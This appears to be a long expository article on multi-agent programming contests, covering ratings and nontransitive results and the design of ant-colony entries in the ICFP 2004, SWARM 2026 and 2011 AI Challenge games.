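Battlecode began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2001. Its founder, Arjun Narayanaswamy, explains in The Tech's *Battlecode at 25* (2025) that he was "absolutely terrible at hardware design" and wanted a software version of the university's popular Lego robot contest. The first game was konane, a Hawaiian board game, and more than 40 teams took part. Within two years the organisers had replaced it with a strategy game between robot armies. More than 400 teams from around the world entered in 2025.

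Every robot in a Battlecode army runs its own copy of the team's program, with its own allowance of computation per turn. The allowance is counted in instructions rather than seconds, so a faster computer gives no advantage. In years when robots can broadcast to the whole army, a headquarters can work out a plan and send orders, which makes control less decentralised than in RoboCup. The students who run the contest devise new rules, robots and goals each year. One of them told MIT News that the strategies "change every year because the game changes". This stops teams from just refining last year's winning program, but it also makes it impossible to measure progress by comparing scores across years.

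### Trying to make teamwork necessary: the Multi-Agent Programming Contest

Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany started the Multi-Agent Programming Contest in 2005 to find out when programming languages designed for agents are better than ordinary ones. Researchers had created such languages, often as small doctoral projects, but had never seriously compared them.

In the first game, agents collected food on a grid and carried it to a store, much as foraging ants do. *The Multi-Agent Programming Contest* (Ahlbrecht, Dix and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the early years the agents ignored their teammates, and the team with the best route-finding often won. For 2008 the organisers designed a cow-herding game that seemed to need cooperation. One team, competing unofficially, came first by having each agent push a single cow on its own. The organisers then made the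 cows flock together and avoid agents more strongly, so that an agent alone could achieve nothing. They concluded that they had to enforce cooperation because rewarding it was not enough.

In the 2019 game, ten agents per team had to assemble shapes out of blocks. Each agent saw only five squares in each direction and did not know its own position, so teammates first had to find one another and fit their partial maps together. These limits did not guarantee decentralised control, because the agents ran on the teams' own computers, where the organisers could not stop a team from pooling everything its agents saw.

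After 15 years of the Multi-Agent Programming Contest, Ahlbrecht and colleagues had not shown that agent languages are clearly superior, although dedicated agent platforms had won every contest since 2011. In the 2022 edition, the latest held, a two-person team using Python came first, ahead of two teams that used the agent language GOAL, according to the contest's results page. Only five teams competed, so the result reflects the people as much as the languages.

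### One commander, many units

The contests that attracted large numbers of programmers mostly used central control. In 2010 the Computer Science Club of the University of Waterloo in Canada ran Planet Wars, sponsored by Google. Each program owned planets that produced ships, and it decided how many ships to send from one planet to another. The club's next contest, in 2011, replaced the fleets with ants, but each program still commanded all of its own ants.

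Two interns at the investment firm Two Sigma devised Halite, which the firm opened to the public in 2016. In the first version, pieces spread over a grid to gain territory. The third version, in 2018, was in effect a foraging game. Ships collected a resource called halite from the sea and carried it home, and they had to leave a patch before collecting there stopped being worthwhile. But each player's program had access to the whole map and could assign every ship, so it did not need trails.

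The Lux AI Challenge has run on the data-science site Kaggle since 2021. In its first season, each program sent workers to gather fuel and build cities that had to survive the night. The winning team trained its program by trial and error. The third season, part of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, hid much of the map and varied some rules from game to game, so programs had to explore and adapt during play.

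Academic conferences have their own contests. David Churchill at Memorial University of Newfoundland runs the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition, in which programs play the commercial game *StarCraft: Brood War*. It aims to encourage and evaluate research on games with hidden information, huge numbers of possible actions and little time to think. The MicroRTS AI Competition began in 2017 and uses a much smaller strategy game. In its main 2025 track, programs could see the whole map and nothing depended on chance, which isolates the difficulty of choosing among very many combinations of moves.

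Planet Wars returned in 2025 under Simon Lucas of Queen Mary University of London, and this time the organisers varied the number of planets, their growth rates and the speed of the ships from game to game. A program tuned to one setting therefore gained little. TeamTitansV3 won at the IEEE Conference on Games in 2025 and at the AAMAS conference in 2026. Lucas (2026) writes in *Planet Wars AI @ IEEE WCCI 2026* that it combines hand-written rules with a simulation of the results of each proposed action. He adds that human ingenuity and reinforcement learning had done best so far, while a program designed with a language model had come third in 2025.

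By 2026, teamwork contests no longer had to simulate battles. The IEEE Conference on Games' *Competitions* for that year included one in which language-model agents played the word game Codenames as a team. The task was to communicate, because the agents had to identify words from one another's clues.

The table compares the main contests in which a side has several units. In the ant contests ICFP 2004 and SWARM 2026, each ant acts on its own.

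| Contest | Units per side | Control tested | What the controller sees | Communication between units | Limit on computation | How a side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core War, 1986 | One program and any copies it starts | Decentralised | Memory addresses it reads | Changes to shared memory | One instruction per turn for the whole side | Opponent can no longer run |
| RoboCup 2D simulation | 11 players | Decentralised, enforced | A noisy view through a limited angle | Ten-byte shouts within 50 metres | Cycles of 0.1 seconds | More goals |
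| Battlecode | Varies by year | Mostly decentralised | The area near each robot | Varies by year | Fixed number of instructions per robot per turn | Goal changes every year |
| Multi-Agent Programming Contest, 2019 | 10 agents | Decentralised, encouraged but not enforced | Five squares in each direction per agent | Unrestricted | 4 seconds per step | More points for assembled shapes |
| Ants, 2011 | A colony that grows with food | Central | Areas around all its ants | Not needed | 0.5 seconds per turn | More points, from attacking enemy hills |
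| Halite III, 2018 | As many ships as the program builds | Central | Whole map | Not needed | 2 seconds per turn | More halite in store |
| Lux AI, season 1, 2021 | Workers, carts and cities | Central | Whole map | Not needed | 3 seconds per turn | More city squares at the end |
| AIIDE StarCraft | An army and its bases | Central | Areas around its units | Not needed | 42 milliseconds per frame | Opponent destroyed, or higher game score at the time limit |
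| Planet Wars, 2025 | Planets and fleets | Central | Whole map, or part of it in one version | Not needed | About 50 milliseconds per decision | More ships, or opponent eliminated |

The figures for Ants come from *Algolog Multi-Agent Programming Seminar 2011* (Villadsen, 2011).

### Ratings, and what they hide

When hundreds of programs enter, organisers cannot always have every pair play often enough to compare them directly. Many use ratings instead. The best-known system is the one that the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. It gives each player a number and predicts the result of a match from the difference between the two numbers:

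expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After the match, each rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how far a single result can move it.

Suppose program A has a rating of 1600, program B has 1400, and K is 32. A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76, and B's is 0.24. If B wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and A loses the same number, so B moves to 1424 and A to 1576. If A wins, it gains only about 8 points because its expected score was already high. Over many matches, an underrated program's rating rises until its results match its expected scores.

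Contests can also use rating differences to decide which matches to skip. In some of its leagues, Gomocup (2025), a contest for programs that play five-in-a-row, did not rematch established programs whose previous ratings were more than 400 points apart. At that gap the stronger program's expected score is at least 0.91, so another match seems to add little.

This reasoning assumes that strength is one quantity. A lead of 200 points corresponds to odds of about 3.2 to 1. If A is 200 points above B and B is 200 above C, the system has to give A odds of 10 to 1 against C, so it cannot represent a case where C usually beats A.

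One such cycle appears in the score table of Axelrod's first tournament, which Rapoport and colleagues reprint. Gordon Tullock's program outscored Martin Shubik's by 318 to 265, Shubik's outscored Leslie Downing's by 271 to 261, and Downing's outscored Tullock's by 243 to 193. By total points Shubik's program came 5th, Downing's 10th and Tullock's 13th, a ranking that does not show that the lowest of the three beat the highest.

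If these three programs played only one another, and each pairing always had the same winner, each program would win half its matches. Their Elo ratings would stay roughly equal and predict an even contest every time, although the outcome of every match was certain.

The winner then depends on how many copies of each program enter. If two more copies of Shubik's program join, Tullock's comes first with three wins in four matches, and if two more copies of Downing's join instead, Shubik's comes first. This is one reason for a rule like that of the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition, which tells entrants that it does not want multiple copies of the same bot. In a knockout where two of the three programs meet in the first round and the third goes straight to the final, the third always wins. Battlecode decides its titles by elimination and seeds the bracket by ratings from practice matches, so a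 cycle among the top teams could let the seeding decide the champion.

Organisers can reduce the problem by publishing the results of every pairing. The Planet Wars RTS organisers ranked programs by average win rate in 2025, but their *IEEE CoG 2025 Results* also links to the head-to-head results, where readers can look for cycles.

### What a contest record is evidence for

A single valid match can prove that something is possible, even if the programmers don't understand why their idea worked. MICE showed that eight instructions, copied often enough, could survive against much more sophisticated opponents, and the cow-herding team showed that a game its designers thought cooperative could be won without cooperation.

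The record can also show which ideas many entrants reach separately. Teams from different universities all left cooperation out of their early Multi-Agent Programming Contest entries, which was good evidence that the game did not reward it. The inference weakens once entrants have read about one another's work, because many similar programs may then reflect one influential article. According to Knight and colleagues, cooperation was high in Axelrod's second tournament partly because entrants had seen tit for tat win the first, and many designed programs that resembled it or worked well with it.

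It is hard to tell from a contest why a program won, because entrants differ in many ways at once. In the 2019 Multi-Agent Programming Contest, the winning team kept one agent waiting in a delivery zone while the others brought it blocks. Its agents also dug straight paths through obstacles, and the team had a planning program that the other teams lacked and members who had experience of the contest. One rival team reported spending 500 to 600 hours on its entry, and another reported 200. Ahlbrecht and colleagues saw no strategy that was clearly better than the rest. The cause was easier to find in RoboCup in 1997, where the deciding factor was a kick rather than teamwork.

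In 1998, RoboCup's organisers came closer to changing one thing at a time. Thirteen teams each played four half-games against the previous year's champion. Each team fielded a full side in the first half-game, then lost a random player in the second, the player whose absence the opponent's representative thought would hurt most in the third, and the goalkeeper in the fourth, with no player returning. Some teams did better with fewer players and others did worse, and the participants were unsure how to analyse the results. Each team played only one half-game under each condition, so luck alone could have produced differences like these.

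## Contests in which each ant acts on its own: ICFP 2004 and SWARM 2026

Two ant contests tested how well a colony can do without a central program controlling it. The 2004 programming contest of the International Conference on Functional Programming (ICFP) set two colonies against each other. SWARM, which the company Moment ran in March 2026, gave a single colony a limited time to collect food. In both, every ant in a colony ran its own copy of the same small program and sensed nothing beyond the neighbouring cells.

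### An ant brain of 10,000 states

*Dinner with Ambiants* (ICFP Programming Contest, 2004) gives the rules of the first contest. Teams had 72 hours to write a finite-state machine for a species of ant. The organisers then matched every entry against every other on randomly generated worlds, twice on each so that each entry played once from each anthill.

A world is a grid of 100 by 100 hexagonal cells with two anthills, ten rocks and eight patches of food that hold 480 particles in all. Each anthill covers 91 cells, and one ant starts on each cell. The species with more food on its anthill after 100,000 rounds wins.

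The machine can have up to 10,000 states. Each state contains one instruction and the number of the state to go to next. The eight instructions are to sense something, set a marker, clear a marker, pick up food, drop food, turn, step forward, and choose the next state at random. An ant carries out one instruction per round but has to rest for 14 rounds after each step, so looking around takes less time than walking, and an ant can take at most about 6,700 steps in a match.

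An ant can test its own cell or one of the three cells in front of it for things such as food, rock, a nestmate, an enemy or a marker. No instruction gives the ant its position or identity.

The specification includes a complete ant with 16 states that leaves no markers. While searching, this ant turns left, turns right or steps forward, each with a probability of one third. If it senses food ahead, it steps onto it and picks it up, then wanders in the same way until it happens to reach its anthill.

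An ant's only memory is its state number. The simplest way to make an ant remember which of six directions it is facing is to write six copies of the program and have the ant switch copies whenever it turns. The state limit has room for 26 copies of a 382-state program, so its ants could remember one of 26 values, which is less than five bits.

Colonies can store more information on the ground. Each species has six markers, each either present in a cell or absent. Real pheromone evaporates, but these markers stay until an ant clears them. An enemy can tell that a cell contains some marker but not which.

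An ant dies if enemies occupy at least five of the six cells around it, and its body turns into three particles of food. In *Abusing Ants for Fun and Profit*, Lynagh, Löh and colleagues calculate that dead ants could supply up to 531 particles, more than the worlds contain at the start.

### How the leading ants played

The main division received 361 ants from 230 teams. Writing thousands of numbered states by hand is impractical, so many entrants first built tools. *ICFPContestEntry* (Storti, 2004) describes a one-person entry with a compiler, which replaced state numbers with labels, and a simulator that could play matches in the background to find the best ants.

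Lynagh, Löh and two teammates won the main division with ants whose program had about 3,100 states. According to their slides, a searching ant walks about, turns at random after a few steps and marks the way home wherever it isn't already marked. It follows any trail to food. An ant that has found food carries it home and leaves a trail back to where the food was. What an ant does after hitting something depends on what it hit. Each ant also keeps track of the direction it is facing, which probably explains much of the program's size. Against an opponent that did nothing, these ants collected all the food in 30,000 to 40,000 rounds, well before the halfway point of the match.

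An entry from Cambridge, named *Linepithema humile* after the Argentine ant, came 13th with only 382 states. At the start of a match, most ants from the two outer rings of the anthill walked straight out, ignoring any food, and painted broad trails that led back to the nest. An ant that found food later wandered until it hit one of these trails and followed it home. It also left a short trail near the food, which made the patch a bigger target for passing ants. The team was surprised at how sparse these short trails could be. Long ones tended to confuse the ants that followed them.

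The team had tested such choices in its own simulator. Random turns slowed the search, for example, so the ants walked straight until something blocked them.

Colonies had to protect the food they collected, because an ant could take food from the enemy's anthill as easily as from open ground. The Cambridge colony kept its food inside a ring of guards. Carriers dropped their food just outside the ring, and a guard stepped out, picked it up, stepped back and dropped it inside.

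A few more ants kept circling on the two rings outside the guards. Away from the corners, a cell on a hexagonal ring touches two cells of the next ring in, two of the next ring out and two of its own, so an enemy just outside the guards already has two of them as neighbours. If one circling ant comes up beside it while two others pass on the outer ring, five of its six neighbours are hostile and it dies, leaving three particles of food within the guards' reach. The ants do this without signalling to each other. The 382 states were enough for trail-laying, homing, guarding and trapping.

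After the contest, the Cambridge team tried its ant against one from Red Team, which had won a separate 24-hour division. Red Team's ants lined up around the opposing anthill and sealed it off in roughly six games out of nine. In the comments on Slashdot's *ICFP 2004 Programming Contest Results* (2004), a member of the winning team called encirclement the main effective tactic against their ants too. But those ants often had more than half the food before an enemy could close the ring.

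Another commenter on Slashdot reported that some ants on Ant Wars, a website where people were still playing the game, already beat the contest winner because they defended their anthills more aggressively. The official ranking measured strength against the other 360 entries, which people had written in three days without seeing their opponents, so it doesn't show that the winning strategy was the best one for the game.

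Other contests have used ants that act separately. McGill University's *Ant Competition FAQ* accompanied a course in which students wrote machines for the ICFP game. A 2005 MATLAB contest barred entrants from passing information between ants through shared variables, so the ants had to leave it in their surroundings, for example as scent. In MathWorks' *Army Ants Contest* (2008), entrants tried to improve a colony while it fought off a colony controlled by other entrants. A Columbia University course project scored a colony on how quickly the queen and at least half of the ants gathered on a single suitable nest site. In *Formic Functions*, each colony has a queen and up to four types of worker, and in each game a player scores one point for each rival whose queen holds less food.

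### Two hundred ants and 64 operations

Moment built SWARM as a hiring test and then opened it to the public, according to armandhammer10's announcement on *Show HN*. The first prize was a trip to Hawaii. The engineer who built the game wrote in the same discussion that it took about 40 hours, with a good deal of help from AI.

*SWARM*, Moment's reference text, describes a simple assembly language in which each instruction does one small thing, such as adding two numbers or looking at a neighbouring cell. Every ant has eight registers, each holding one 32-bit number. In each tick, an ant's program runs until the ant moves, picks up food or drops it, or until it has used 64 operations. If the program needs 65 operations to decide on a step, the ant moves only every other tick. *brain.ant*, by cristoper, describes an entry that came 43rd with 654 points. Its searching ants were slow because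 they did not always reach a decision within 64 operations.

Ants can mark the ground with four kinds of pheromone. A mark has a strength from 0 to 255, and repeated marks add up. All marks weaken after every tick but never spread to other cells.

| | ICFP 2004 | SWARM 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colony | 91 ants against 91 opponents | 200 ants, no opponent |
| Grid | 100 × 100 hexagonal cells | 128 × 128 square cells |
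| Duration | 100,000 rounds, at most one step every 15 | 2,000 ticks, at most one step in each |
| Program | Up to 10,000 states | Up to 1,000 instructions |
| An ant's memory | The number of its state (about 13 bits) | Eight registers (256 bits) and its place in the program |
| Marks | Six, present or absent, permanent | Four, with strengths, fading |
| Sensing | Own cell and three cells in front | Own cell and four neighbours |
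| Ants per cell | One | Any number |
| Aim | More food than the opponent | As large a share of the food as possible |

The score is the share of the available food that the colony delivers, averaged over 120 maps and multiplied by 1,000. The maps come from 12 generators, some of which produce open ground. Others produce a maze, a wall with a few narrow crossings and all the food on the far side, or a fortress with its food deep inside concentric walls. The same program always gets the same score, so entrants could compare two versions without allowing for chance.

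SWARM was also less tidy as a testbed. Its published rules omitted the limit of 1,000 instructions, which entrants discovered when they hit it. During the contest, a participant found that one instruction gave wrong results, without raising an error, when used as the reference text showed.

### One entry, from 70 points to 706

Hall of Dreams' *Agents and Ants* (2026) describes in detail an entry that finished 30th and gives the scores of many of its versions. In the first version, which scored about 70 points, ants walked in random directions, chose a new one when they hit a wall and headed back as soon as they found food. Aimless walking covers ground slowly, and an ant that picked a new direction at every step would typically be only about 45 cells from its start after 2,000 ticks.

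The next version raised the score to 190 with a Lévy walk, in which the ant repeatedly picks a random direction and walks straight for a random distance. The distances follow a power law, with the probability of a distance L proportional to L^(−μ) and μ usually between 1 and 3. If μ is 2, about half of the distances are at least 2 cells, a tenth are at least 10 and a hundredth are at least 100. The short walks search one area, and the occasional long one takes the ant somewhere new.

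In the final program, a fifth of the walks were at least 46 cells long, compared with about 2 per cent under a power law with μ = 2. The entrant attributed this to the best mix shifting towards longer walks when there are 200 ants. The longer walks fit the Cambridge team's finding that straight walking was faster, and they mean that the final ants were hardly doing a Lévy walk in the strict sense.

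The third mechanism let each ant find its way home. The ant kept two numbers, how far it was east or west of the nest and how far north or south, and updated one of them at every step. An ant that had walked 12 cells east, 5 north and 3 west was 9 east and 5 north of the nest, so it could return in 14 steps. On finding food, the ant stored the position, carried the food home and then went back to the same place for more. To save registers, the program packed both coordinates into one number by adding 128 to each, multiplying the first by 256 and adding the second, so that 9 and 5 became 137 × 256 + 133 = 35,205. This version scored about 277.

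Walls were now the main obstacle. An ant that bounced off a wall and tried again could get stuck there for the rest of the game. The entrant's first attempts to make ants follow walls failed so badly that the idea was recorded in the project log as a dead end. Then a simpler version, in which an ant that hit a wall walked along it for 15 steps before resuming its ordinary search, scored 360. Making half of the ants keep the wall on their left and the other half on their right added 21 points, and removing some restrictions on wall-following raised the score to about 420.

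Ants carrying food needed a stricter rule, because they had a particular place to reach:

1. When a wall blocks the way home, the ant records its distance from the nest in steps, which is the sum of its two displacements, ignoring signs.
2. It follows the wall, always keeping it on the same side.
3. It leaves the wall as soon as its distance is smaller than the recorded one.

Each detour therefore ends closer to the nest than it began, and the ant doesn't keep going back and forth in a dead end. Detours can still be long. On the Gauntlet maps, where a series of walls with small gaps separates the food from the nest, an ant that turned the wrong way might have to go round most of the map and along several walls, which could take about 1,000 of the 2,000 ticks.

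Up to this point the colony had no working trails to food. More than half of the final 706 points had come from 200 ants searching, remembering and carrying with almost no help from each other. A large group can do well at a shared task with very little coordination, so a high score alone does not show that a colony is coordinating.

The entrant had also failed with a dozen or so ways of using pheromone trails. The coding assistants that wrote most of the code had offered a plausible theory for every failure, but when the entrant finally watched the ants on the screen, they were not dropping any pheromone. After a few rounds of debugging, the program scored 622. Further repairs raised the score to 678, and the final entry scored 706. The winner, rosewang01, scored 857.

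cristoper wrote an entry by hand, without a language model, and arrived at much the same design. The ants kept track of their position relative to the nest, followed walls on the way home and left one trail towards the food and another towards the nest. This is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because both entrants had started from the same reference text, which recommended marking while carrying food and came with a sample program that used two trails.

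### Which way along the trail?

An ant that steps onto a trail to food has to work out which end the food is at, and permanent marks let it do so exactly. The Cambridge team saw that a rival's ants had marked each cell with the remainder when its distance from the nest is divided by 3, so the marks going outwards were 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0 and so on. An ant on a cell marked 1 can tell that the neighbour marked 0 is closer to the nest and the one marked 2 is farther away. Two values would not be enough, because the cells on either side of the ant would have the same mark. Two of the six ICFP markers can encode three values, since a cell can contain the first, the second or both. The Cambridge ants used three such patterns on their own trails.

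W3C's *Ant Foraging*, a web simulation, uses the strength of the pheromone marks instead. Each ant keeps an estimate that depends on how long ago it left the nest or the food, and it adds pheromone only where the existing mark is weaker than this estimate. Where the mark is stronger, the ant raises its estimate to match. The marks therefore get stronger towards the place where the ants started.

In SWARM, an ant can get a rough direction from the strength of the marks without any calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that a carrier adds 100 units to each cell on its way home and that marks lose one unit per tick. After a 30-step trip, the cell at the food has faded to about 70 while the cell at the nest still has 100, so a searching ant should walk towards the weaker marks.

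Heavy traffic spoils this signal. If carriers follow one another ten cells apart and each tops the marks up to the maximum of 255, the strength falls from 255 just behind one carrier to about 246 and then jumps back to 255 at the next. At the jump, no neighbouring cell on the trail is weaker than the ant's own, so the rule gives no answer. In Hall of Dreams' program, uneven marks made ants turn round in the middle of a straight trail. The version that scored 622 fixed this by making an ant on a straight stretch keep going whatever the strengths were. The final rule for an ant without food was roughly this:

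```
if there is food next to the ant:
    step onto it and pick it up
else if the ant is standing on a trail:
    if the trail continues ahead and does not branch:
        step ahead
    else:
        check ahead, left, right and back, in that order
        step onto the first open cell with a weaker mark
        if there is none, step onto the first open cell with any mark
        if there is none, explore and ignore trails for 20 ticks
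else if there is a trail on a neighbouring cell:
    step onto it
else:
    explore
```

Without the 20-tick pause, an ant that gave up at the end of a dead trail would notice the trail again on the next tick, follow it to the same dead end and never leave.

Ants with food had a simpler rule. They followed any trail they could sense, on the assumption that other carriers had made it on their way to the nest. If they sensed no trail, they used their remembered displacement. They marked every cell they crossed. The entrant tried several conditions for when a carrier should leave marks, and each lowered the score.

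The searching ants' trail rule took 71 instructions, and the program contained a separate copy for each of the four directions. The four copies made up 284 of the final entry's 927 instructions, nearly a third.

### When ants can sense only one cell

The entrant had read papers on ant behaviour, search theory and earlier contests, but many of their methods failed in SWARM. Most assumed that ants could sense things at a distance or that pheromone spread by itself. In NetLogo's ant model, for example, ants can smell a spreading trail without having crossed it.

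A SWARM ant can read a mark only from the marked cell or one of its four neighbours. It can therefore detect a trail 40 cells long from about 120 cells, less than 1 per cent of the map. If ants could read marks from up to five steps away, each mark would be readable from 61 cells instead of five.

This is why marking the gaps in walls did not help, although the coding assistants repeatedly suggested it. An ant can read such a mark only when it has almost reached the gap, and by then it is usually following the wall that leads there. Ants that specialised in spreading pheromone were limited in the same way.

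Another method from the literature is to follow only trails of medium strength, since strong ones are likely to be crowded and weak ones out of date. In SWARM, the medium trails either faded before ants could use them or were worse than the ones the ants ignored. The crowding this method is meant to prevent also never really occurred, because only ants right next to a trail could join it.

Trails can help even when ants sense them only at short range, as the jump to 622 points showed. ICFP ants also sensed only adjacent cells, and the leading teams there relied on trails. The Cambridge team laid broad home trails over much of the map before ants needed them, which was possible because the marks were permanent. In SWARM, carriers had to keep renewing their trails.

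Some ideas worked as intended but made little difference. On the maze maps, the entrant had ants mark dead ends so that other ants would treat them as walls. The ants did close off dead ends, but the score barely changed because they were losing time in loops.

### Identical programs, different behaviour

Ants running the same program do the same thing in the same situation unless something distinguishes them. In SWARM's final stages, Hall of Dreams' ants marked every cell they visited with blue pheromone, and exploring ants headed for the neighbour with the least blue. At first the program checked north, east, south and west in that order and chose the last one checked in a tie. On unexplored ground all four directions tied, so all 200 ants drifted the same way. The entrant fixed this by starting each check from a random direction. The whole exploration rule added only about 18 points, most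 of them on maps with a dividing wall.

In the ICFP game, ants could take on different jobs because of the random instruction and their different starting positions. An ant could not read its own number, but it could work out its position in the anthill from its surroundings, so the Cambridge colony could assign ants in the outer rings to lay trails. The colony filled other jobs partly at random, so it chose slightly more guards than it needed in case of gaps.

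SWARM ants can read their number, from 0 to 199, which makes the colony easy to divide. Even-numbered ants followed walls on one side and odd-numbered ants on the other. Larger differences in behaviour were not worthwhile. The entrant tried scouts with their own search method, but they did not find food much faster, and the main difficulty was carrying food home. A friend of the entrant planned a separate state machine for every ant, which would have left an average of five instructions per ant. That entry finished 117th with 305 points.

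Individual ants can also change roles during a game. An ant that keeps a wall on its left both on the way to food and on the way back returns round the other side of the obstacle, so it has to switch sides to retrace its path. On the Gauntlet maps, Hall of Dreams' ants switched when they started for home. Those that had found the short way out also came home the short way, while the others took the long way twice. The colony delivered more, because in a game of limited length a trip that is short both ways is worth much more than two trips that are short only one way.

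Traffic rules mattered most in the ICFP game, where only one ant fits on a cell and an ant carrying food along a narrow trail can be blocked by outgoing ants. The Cambridge team's broad trails reduced these jams, and the winners gave their ants different reactions to different obstacles. SWARM ants can share a cell, so they never block one another, but they can waste time on food that others have already reached. A rule that spread ants out around busy food patches added about 40 points on the maps with a dividing wall.

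### What the score history cannot separate

It is risky to credit each mechanism in Hall of Dreams with the points gained when it was added. For the trail fix, the account lists about 420 points for the last version before the successful trails and 622 for the first version with them. But a test log from the hours in between lists 579 points for the version then in use. Some of the roughly 202-point gain must therefore have come from earlier changes, which the account does not identify.

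A change's measured effect also depends on which changes came before it. Trails might have looked weak if ants had still been getting stuck on walls, and wall-following might have looked better or worse in a program with trails. When the entrant later removed all the refinements to the length of the walks at once, the score fell by 28 points, but removing any single one lowered it by only five or six. A mechanism can also score badly because of a bug, as trails did at first, and the entrant reached many other verdicts from equally hasty tests. The entrant wrote that continuing the project would probably mean retrying many of the failed ideas.

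Small differences in score between entries mean little, because the contest always used the same 120 maps and entrants could submit as often as they liked. cristoper counted more than 27,000 submissions and suspected that many were automated searches for better constants. A program tuned like this may fit those maps better than new ones. cristoper's program had scored 700 on one set of test maps but got 654 on the official set. Automatic tuning also did not always beat tuning by hand, as Hall of Dreams found when a six-hour search through thousands of variants reached 688 and the best score by hand was 690.

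After the deadline, the same entrant changed the route that ants took back to their food and reached 713. The earlier route was an L-shaped guess. The new one led each ant to the place where it had last left a wall, and from there it could pick up the trail. This improvement doesn't show why the program still trailed the winner's 857 by 144 points. The winner may have used a mechanism that neither Hall of Dreams nor cristoper tried, or cleaner versions of the ones they did.

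## A contest in which one program commands every ant: the 2011 AI Challenge

In SWARM and the ICFP game, an ant that found food could tell its nestmates only by marking the ground. In Ants, the game of the 2011 AI Challenge, one program received what all of a colony's ants saw and gave each ant its orders. Cameron (2011), the contest's lead organiser, described it in *Calling all programmers! The AI Challenge is on* as "run by students for students". *Build a better ant in the Google AI Challenge* (UMBC, 2011), a University of Maryland notice, reported that the organisers were volunteers, again sponsored by Google, whose group grew out of the Waterloo club behind Planet Wars. The notice also connected the contest with emergent behaviour. The winner's description of his program seems to support this connection, but the rules make it doubtful.

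### How a game runs

Stanislav Fifik, a student in Prague who entered the contest, restates its specification in his thesis, *Automated Player for Game AI Challenge* (2012). The map is a grid that wraps round at the edges, with water as an obstacle. Each colony has one or more hills. At the start of a turn, a program learns about every square that at least one of its ants can see, including any food, hills and enemy ants there. It can then order each ant to move one square north, south, east or west. The game carries out all the orders at once, in five phases:

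1. All ants move. Ants that end up on the same square die.
2. Ants within range of enemies fight.
3. An ant that is still alive on an enemy hill destroys it.
4. Hills produce new ants, one for each piece of food collected earlier. A hill can produce only one ant per turn, and none while an ant is standing on it.
5. Ants collect the food next to them. If ants of two colonies are next to the same piece, it disappears.

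Food makes the colony grow but, unlike in SWARM, does not add directly to the score. A colony starts with one point per hill, gains two for each enemy hill it destroys and loses one for each of its own hills that is destroyed. If two colonies have one hill each, one successful attack changes the score from 1–1 to 3–0.

Each program had 500 milliseconds per turn. A program that took longer was out of the game, and its ants stood still while the other programs went on playing. The entrant who came 71st reported in *AI Challenge 2011 Results* that there were 7,897 entrants and that fast languages such as Java, C and C++ dominated. A program's rank therefore partly reflects how quickly it ran.

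### Two ants against one

Combat depends on the number of enemy ants within each ant's attack range, which Fifik calls the ant's distraction. An ant kills every enemy in range whose distraction is equal to or greater than its own.

Suppose two red ants are fighting one blue ant, and both are in range of it. Each red ant has one enemy in range, so its distraction is 1. The blue ant has two, so its distraction is 2. Because the blue ant's distraction is higher, it dies and both red ants survive.

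If the second red ant is one step too far away, the first red ant and the blue ant both have a distraction of 1, and both die. Three ants against two, all in range of one another, kill both enemies without losing any of their own. So a small local majority is worth far more than a small majority over the whole map.

Ants from all other colonies count as enemies, so a blue ant in range of one red ant and one green ant has a distraction of 2. If the red and green ants are out of each other's range, they kill the blue ant and both survive, even though they are enemies.

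### A scent that spreads from the food

Many entrants moved their ants by a method called collaborative diffusion. Alexander Repenning, in *Collaborative Diffusion* (2006), proposed it for games such as Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player's character through a maze. His students usually tried to write cleverer ghosts, which kept getting stuck behind walls. Repenning let the floor do the work instead:

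1. Each goal has a fixed high value, say 1,000. All other squares start at 0.
2. In each pass, every open square takes a new value, which is the old one plus D times the sum of the differences between its four neighbours' values and its own. If D is 0.25, the old value cancels out and the new one is simply the average of the four neighbours.
3. Walls always have the value 0, so the scent has to go round them.
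4. A square with a pursuer on it also counts as 0, so pursuers block the scent.
5. Each pursuer steps to the neighbouring square with the highest value.

As an example, take a map of three rows and five columns with a wall around it and another in the middle. There is food in the second square of the top row. After one pass, the squares on either side of the food have the value 250. After two passes, the next squares along have 62.5, and after three the scent has reached the squares beyond them with 15.6. If the passes continue, and there are no ants on the map yet, the values settle at these:

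```
 268    FOOD    268    71.8   19.2
71.8    wall   wall    wall    5.2
19.2     5.2    1.5     0.7    1.5
```

The wall separates an ant on the bottom row from the food directly above it. The square on the ant's left has the value 19.2 and the one on its right has 1.5, so the ant goes left, although this increases its straight-line distance from the food. It reaches the food in four steps.

Suppose a second ant arrives on the same square when the first has just moved into the bottom left corner. The first ant blocks the scent from that side, which leaves a value of 0 on the second ant's left. The value on its right is about 0.09, from scent that has come round the other end of the wall, so the second ant goes right. Its eight-step trip would be wasted if there were only one piece of food, but it might find other food on the way. In Pac-Man this blocking effect traps the player. When Repenning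 put five ghosts together at one end of a maze with five routes, each took a different route, although the program had no rule for dividing them up.

Repenning also simulated a soccer match in which the players changed the scent as well as following it. Each player's square multiplied the scent of the goal the player was attacking by 1.08 and the scent of the goal it was defending by 0.8. The ball moved to the neighbouring square with the highest value, so a player tended to pass to an unmarked teammate, although the program had no rule for passing. Repenning showed this with selected scenes and gave no results against other soccer programs.

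Unlike a pheromone trail, the scent spreads from the food as soon as one ant sees it, even over ground that no ant has crossed on the way home. Repenning points out that the method has no equivalent in the physical world, because a real soccer field doesn't compute. The method isn't directly relevant to robots, which have to do all their computing themselves.

### Counting steps instead

The main alternative was breadth-first search, which starts at the food and numbers the squares next to it 1, the unnumbered squares next to those 2, and so on. On the same map it gives:

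```
   1    FOOD      1       2      3
   2    wall   wall    wall      4
   3       4      5       6      5
```

An ant that always steps to a lower number takes a shortest path. A lone ant takes the same route under both methods here, but a search needs much less work than diffusion when starting from scratch. The largest maps had 200 × 200 squares, and a search visits each of the 40,000 at most once. Diffusion must update the whole map once for every step the scent travels, so food 100 steps away would need four million updates. However, diffusion can keep its values from one turn to the next, and Repenning emphasises that the work does not grow with the number of pursuers. *AI Challenge* (2011), a review by a contestant, found that the work of a search is also nearly independent of the number of ants if it starts from the goals rather than from each ant.

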